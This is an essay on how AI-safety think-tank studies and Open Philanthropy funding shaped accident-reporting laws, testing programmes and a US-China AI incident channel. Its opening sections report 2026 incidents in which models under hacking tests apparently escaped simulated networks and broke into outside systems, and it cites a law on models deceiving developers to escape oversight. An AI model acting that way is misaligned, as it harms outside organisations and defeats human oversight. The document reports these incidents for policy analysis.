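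The California definition is much narrower than what Arnold and Toner wanted. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A third covers models that deceive their developers to escape oversight, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. From what the companies have disclosed, the break-ins of 2026 probably met none of these conditions. They were among the most useful near misses on record, and the public learned of them largely because those involved chose to publish.

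European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents, including serious damage to property, to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code that explains how to comply gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the law exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company could argue that a simulated network was not a real-world test, even if the model escaped it.

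There is little sign that the brief caused any of this. California's law followed a report by experts the governor appointed, and the European rules followed years of negotiation that began before 2021. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, Congress and a dozen state legislatures are considering reporting rules. Incidents that harmed nobody may be the hardest to include, because companies have the least reason to admit to them.

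After the break-ins, both companies gave investigators from METR access to their records. Anthropic's agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. This is something like an aviation inquiry, except that airlines cannot choose their investigators or negotiate how long an inquiry will last. Anthropic agreed to only eight weeks at first, and any extension needs both sides' consent.

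### Testing and research money

Arnold and Toner wanted Congress to fund a National AI Testbed, a digital platform where public agencies and private companies could stress-test AI systems. NIST, the federal standards agency, would build it. NIST has since built parts of such a platform. In 2024 it released Dioptra, free software for measuring how well a model withstands attacks, and its center for AI standards now tests companies' most advanced models. The platform described in the brief was more general and would have covered power-grid software and medical tools as well as chatbots. Congress had already ordered a risk-management framework from NIST, which came out in January 2023 and is voluntary for companies.

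The 2026 break-ins also complicate this recommendation, because testing caused them and Arnold and Toner had treated testing as a way to prevent accidents. To find out how well a model can hack, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to break into something. AISI had the government expertise that the brief called for, and its tests still affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Governments need safe places to run such tests as well as people who can design them.

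Arnold and Toner wrote that almost none of the billions spent on AI went to safety research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for work on the safety of learning systems, the first grants from a $20 million programme run with philanthropic funders. The government was then spending more than $1 billion a year on non-military AI research. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which closely match the brief's concerns.

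CSET also tried to measure AI safety research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) mapped publications on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of failure. In 2024 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, where Arnold had become the lead analyst, estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. Such counts leave out companies' unpublished work, an omission that probably matters more now.

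### Sharing safety with rivals

The brief's last recommendation was to work with other countries, perhaps even China, which "faces the same accident risks". Arnold and Toner took this idea from an earlier CSET paper, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019). Andrew Imbrie, who had worked at the State Department, wrote it with Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military. They asked how the United States could cooperate on safety with China and Russia while competing with both.

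Imbrie and Kania feared that armed forces would rush unreliable systems into use to get ahead. Their example was Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would navigate on its own. Geist and Lohn had discussed it under the name Status-6. In an article that CSET republished, Imbrie and Kania imagined one getting lost and entering another country's waters.

Imbrie and Kania acknowledged the main drawback of cooperation on AI safety. Better safety research makes accidents and miscalculations less likely, but it also makes AI more reliable, which could help a rival deploy better weapons sooner. They did not try to determine which effect was larger. During the Cold War, the United States had offered to share the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Imbrie and Kania thought fail-safe mechanisms for AI might be a modern equivalent. The comparison is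 weaker for safety methods that also improve a weapon's aim, and Danzig's proposals have the same problem.

They therefore recommended that governments first agree on what basic terms meant, then compare testing methods, and only later consider sharing technology. Unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track 2 dialogues, could help prepare for official ones. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, adds that the paper drew on Apollo-Soyuz, the joint American and Soviet space mission of 1975, and advised the organisers of Track 2 meetings to measure their results and report them to officials.

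*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) makes the trade-off more precise by assessing how far each kind of research could advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that ways of verifying agreements and shared protocols are relatively suitable subjects for cooperation. Accident reports are harder to classify. A company that told China how its model had broken into outside systems would give a useful warning, but also reveal how well the model could hack.

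### The incident channel with China

Unofficial contacts developed much as Imbrie and Kania had hoped. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution began a dialogue in October 2019, two months before the CSET paper. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). ChinaTalk cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

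Official contact was much less regular. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made their statement about nuclear weapons that November. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Trump administration then showed little interest and concentrated on chips. The two sides also understand "AI safety" very differently. Imbrie and Kania observed this in 2019, when Chinese officials already included threats to social stability in the term.

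In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit in September. This is the closest match to CSET's advice on China, but Danzig had already proposed shared systems for reporting accidents in 2018, and both governments had new reasons to act after the break-ins in the summer of 2026.

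A channel needs people on both sides who can assess the reports they receive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the technical skill to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy. An American official told of a runaway Chinese model might have to consult several agencies before anyone could say whether it was dangerous.

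In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. CISS likewise wants the two countries to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. The maritime agreement is a useful precedent partly because of its failures. China called off the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

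## Why some of these studies had more influence than others

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles advice that Danzig gave in 2018 and Imbrie and Kania gave in their December 2019 CSET paper, but there is no public account of where the two governments got the idea. The same is true of most policies that match these studies. No known official statement cites any of the studies as the reason for a policy, so the third column below is inferred from content and timing. The other columns are based on citations, news stories and published biographies, though holding a post does not prove that someone used it to promote a study.

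| Study | Who read or cited it | Closest match in policy | Possible carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2017 | *Wired*, The Washington Times, the Congressional Research Service, a Chinese government think tank | Work on forged video by NIST and the NSA | Allen at the Pentagon's AI center, Matheny at CSET and RAND |
| RAND, 2018 | Readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the World Economic Forum's website | Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Geist through his later book, Lohn at CSET |
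| Oxford, 2018 | Students on a course about AI safety, later researchers | None, since it asked governments for nothing | Dafoe at DeepMind, GovAI, people at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Scharre at CNAS, 2016 | UN delegates, arms control campaigners | A 2023 exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Scharre, who had already led the drafting of the Pentagon's rules |
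| Danzig at CNAS, 2018 | A large funder, later writers on superintelligence | The incident channel with China | Danzig, and the founders of CSET |
| CSET, 2021 | *National Defense* magazine | Accident reporting in California and Europe | Toner and Arnold |

Publicity and lasting influence did not go together. In its report for 2018, GovAI counted more than 50 news outlets that had covered its paper on malicious uses of AI, and noted that the expert survey Dafoe helped run was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 by one measure. GovAI gave no such figure for the research agenda, but of all these studies, the agenda had the most people go on to important jobs.

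### The people who connected the studies

Jason Matheny connects more of these studies than anyone else, although he wrote none of them. He worked at Oxford early in his career, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018 and commissioned the Belfer study there. In January 2019 he became the founding director of CSET, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). RAND named him president effective 5 July 2022 (citybiz, 2022), and he still held the post in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

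Matheny had long wanted to influence policy by training people. In his Harvard talk, which the Belfer Center transcribed, he told students there was "nothing close to the pipeline of expertise" that policy on machine learning would need, and urged think tanks to build one. CSET made preparing people for policy jobs one of its main goals, and RAND started a training programme in technology policy after he arrived.

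Danzig commented on drafts of both the Belfer study and the Oxford agenda. He is now a trustee emeritus of RAND, and the Belfer Center's current director, Meghan O'Sullivan, sits on RAND's board, according to RAND's *Leadership*. Lohn, who co-wrote RAND's paper on nuclear war, had moved to CSET by the end of 2020.

According to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, Toner worked as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre. She joined CSET when it opened. According to CSET's announcement, she became its interim head on 2 September 2025. She is now its executive director.

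These links make agreement between the studies weaker evidence. Danzig, Dafoe, and Arnold and Toner all favoured some cooperation with rivals on safety. They may all have been right, but their judgements were not independent, since Danzig had commented on Dafoe's draft, Dafoe had thanked Toner, and Toner had handled a grant for Danzig's report.

### *National Power After AI*

Matthew Daniels brought ideas from inside the Pentagon into this group. He worked at the Office of Net Assessment, advised Allen and Chan on the Belfer study and later commented on CSET's brief about accidents. In July 2021, the same month as that brief, CSET published *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang 2021), its broadest account of how AI might change competition between states. Daniels and Chang wrote that it had "benefitted directly" from the Office of Net Assessment's 2016 summer study. This is one of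 the few public traces of that study, though they did not say which of their ideas came from it.

Daniels and Chang objected to treating AI as something that makes aircraft, businesses and countries perhaps 10% faster and stronger. On that view, the country that adopts the most AI soonest wins. They compared a major invention to a change in the natural environment, which can turn an old weakness into a strength, and described three ways it could alter power:

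- It can make new things valuable, as railways did for steel and nuclear weapons did for uranium.
- It can change the value of what states already have. Modern navies, for example, made oceans less useful as a defence.
- It can change what states try to achieve. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquering land was one of the main ways to get richer. Afterwards, a state could also grow by making its own workers more productive.

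For AI, the main example of a newly valuable resource was computing power. From 2012, the amount used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in just over five years. The United States and its allies controlled much of what a country needs to make the most advanced chips. AI could also give authoritarian governments an advantage from the data they had already collected by spying on their own people.

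Daniels and Chang wrote about machines that gradually replace human mental work. Such machines might eventually have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would make them transformative AI in Dafoe's sense. Daniels and Chang also warned about accidents. Like JASON, they thought AI needed a proper engineering discipline, and they quoted the computer scientist Michael Jordan's comparison of AI to bridges built before civil engineering existed.

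Their advice on computing power is consistent with the chip restrictions of October 2022, but so are Allen's 2019 report on China and the RAND workshops of 2017. Personnel moves are better evidence of a link. Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House while Matheny was there, and the Washington Examiner cites a description of Buchanan as one of the key architects of the restrictions. Daniels had also left for a government job by the time his paper came out.

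### Who paid

Open Philanthropy funded four of the institutions behind these studies. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and it gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table adds up grants listed by Open Philanthropy and by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, along with one that GovAI reported.

| Recipient | Total | Main purpose |
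|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019–2021 | $101.9 million | Founding and running the center |
| RAND, 2023–2025 | $32 million | Technology and security, including a training programme |
| RAND, separately | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| CNAS, from 2022 | $13.5 million | AI policy and governance |
| CNAS, 2017–2020 | $0.8 million | Work by Danzig and Scharre |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | £13.3 million | The institute that housed Dafoe's group |

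The smallest of these sums, $260,000, may have mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy gave it to CNAS in August 2017 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner was the grant investigator. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* says the money allowed Danzig to produce *Technology Roulette*, and records a further $400,352 in September 2018 to spread the report's ideas.

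Four months later, Open Philanthropy gave CSET a founding grant of $55 million. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* cites Danzig's report in explaining the grant. The funder shared Danzig's view that officials often cared too much about technological superiority. This is the clearest documented link between one of the studies and a major decision, although a philanthropist made the decision, not a government. Danzig may not have changed anyone's mind, because Open Philanthropy had supported him in 2017 partly because it already shared his concerns.

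Open Philanthropy relied heavily on Matheny and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He went to the White House in early 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August. CSET put that round at $42 million and its total funding at more than $100 million. Other foundations gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation lists $3 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in 2022 (*Georgetown University*), and the Rockefeller Foundation lists $250,000 in 2023 (*Georgetown University*).

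In April 2023, after Matheny had moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for him to spend at his discretion, explaining that his earlier work had impressed it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. RAND received three more gifts in 2024, including $6 million that Matheny allocated to its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre on China. None of these gifts paid for Geist and Lohn's paper, which was five years old when the first arrived.

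### The critics and their targets

Critics say this money gave one wealthy couple's priorities too much weight in Washington. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the story.

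In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wrote that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee a few weeks before the order. He pointed to the $16 million that RAND had received from Open Philanthropy in 2023. He also objected that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places AI specialists in government and think tanks, and on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Cruz thought the order would protect established AI companies and lead to censorship.

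RAND replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson later said that Matheny had no role in drafting the order. RAND's involvement is documented, but its extent is disputed. The episode suggests that a think tank's staff can influence policy by testifying and supplying text at the right time. It is little evidence of the 2018 paper's influence, because the paper contained no such proposals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

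Buchanan's appointment attracted similar criticism. Matheny brought him into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 the company urged the Trump administration to keep the chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

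Other critics make almost the opposite complaint to Cruz's. They fear that attention to distant catastrophes distracts Congress from immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. Both complaints could be partly true, so it is hard to say in which direction the money influenced policy.

CSET's record does not suggest that its funder dictated conclusions. Open Philanthropy worried in 2019 that heavy regulation of AI would be premature and that officials were too keen on superiority. Daniels and Chang nevertheless wrote to help the United States compete with China, and Buchanan helped restrict China's access to chips. The stronger criticism is that a funder that chooses which experts can work full time for five years affects what officials hear, even if it never asks anyone to change a sentence. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already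 agree with them.

### The Hague Centre's report

A 2017 study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies makes a useful comparison because it discussed superintelligence and the Dutch defence ministry helped to fund the programme behind it, but it came from outside the American network. De Spiegeleire and colleagues, who wrote it, complained that most thinking on military AI assumed armed forces would do much the same things as before.

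One study defined narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, and suggested what a small or medium-sized country should do about each in four layers of defence: the armed forces, the defence ministry, the rest of government and a wider "ecosystem" of companies and citizens. For narrow AI in the armed forces, it suggested watching the leaders and buying from them when a good opportunity arose, since such a country could not match American or Chinese spending. According to the study, narrow AI would offer better value in the ministry's paperwork and in work with private companies.

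De Spiegeleire and his co-authors concluded that general AI called for a review of whether existing forces would still be useful. They reported that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century, within the period defence ministries already planned for, and superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. The Congressional Research Service put general AI "many decades" away and did not pursue the question. The call for a review was more sensible, because a ship ordered in 2017 might still be in service in 2050.

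Their advice on superintelligence was much less specific. They suggested a dialogue with everyone concerned and a "fundamental rethink of defense", but didn't propose a budget, a deadline or a ministry office for the rethink. They also reprinted the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines that AI researchers and others had drawn up that year.

The Hague Centre's 2017 report had little visible effect on policy. In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted an international summit on military AI and announced a commission there. The Hague Centre later ran the commission's secretariat, which shows that the government still trusted the institute, but any link to the 2017 report is only an inference.

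The report's influence is easiest to trace through Matthijs Maas, one of its three authors. He worked with Dafoe's centre, and Dafoe named him in the smaller group of people to whom the agenda owed most. In 2018 Maas also presented research that applied the theory of "normal accidents" to AI, as Scharre had done for weapons.

### Testing the explanations

There are only a few of these studies, and several possible causes of influence often occurred together. Comparing the studies can therefore weaken an explanation but cannot prove one.

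Having an official client seems to help less than one might expect. The Belfer study suggests that it can help, since Jason Matheny, who asked for the study, went on to run two of the institutions that took the subject further. But the Hague report had no obvious influence on policy, despite the Dutch ministry's support. The difference may be that Matheny kept working on AI after the study, while a ministry's staff rotate and its interest can lapse.

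A concrete request to a named agency makes influence easier to detect, though not necessarily more likely. Allen and Chan asked NIST and the NSA to work on forgeries, and both did. Their request for dedicated safety organisations was just as clear, but the closest result was a small civilian institute six years later. The forgery work cost less and took no power from anyone, whereas a safety office with authority could delay projects that generals wanted.

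Near-term framing helped with officials. The Congressional Research Service cited the Belfer study's discussion of image recognition and ignored its passages on superintelligence. Dafoe put superintelligence in the first paragraph of his agenda and still helped to build a field, but he had different readers, some of whom later became the officials and executives whom others were trying to reach. Near-term framing may be the better choice for an author who wants a decision this year but the worse one for recruiting people.

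Funding seems to have bought expertise and access more than the adoption of any particular recommendation. CSET, the strongest example of funding's importance, could hire specialists from intelligence agencies and keep them working for years, but its brief on AI accidents has no documented effect on any law. Allen and Chan's study reached newspapers and Chinese officials without a think tank of that size behind it.

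The authors' later jobs explain less of the studies' influence than their number and prestige suggest. Allen is the best test because he went to work at the Pentagon's AI center, yet the Pentagon did not create the dedicated safety organisation he had recommended. RAND is better evidence that later jobs mattered, if one counts Matheny, who was a client and not an author. RAND's researchers set superintelligence aside in 2018, but by 2025, under Matheny, RAND was studying general AI and extinction.

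Expert concern and rivalry between states could produce policy without public alarm. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons and restricted chip exports to China. Public attention after the release is a simpler explanation for why governments acted, and it fits the British and American safety institutes, which were announced a year later.

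RAND's change of direction is hard to attribute to one cause because the likely causes came close together. Matheny arrived in July 2022, ChatGPT appeared four months later, and the $5.5 million gift followed in April 2023. Brookings, an older Washington think tank that Matheny has never led, offers a rough comparison. Scholars from across Brookings debated AI's threat to human existence in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (September 2026), more than a year after RAND had published on extinction. Public attention would probably have brought RAND to the subject eventually, but Matheny's interest and the money he could spend may explain why it started sooner and did much more than Brookings.
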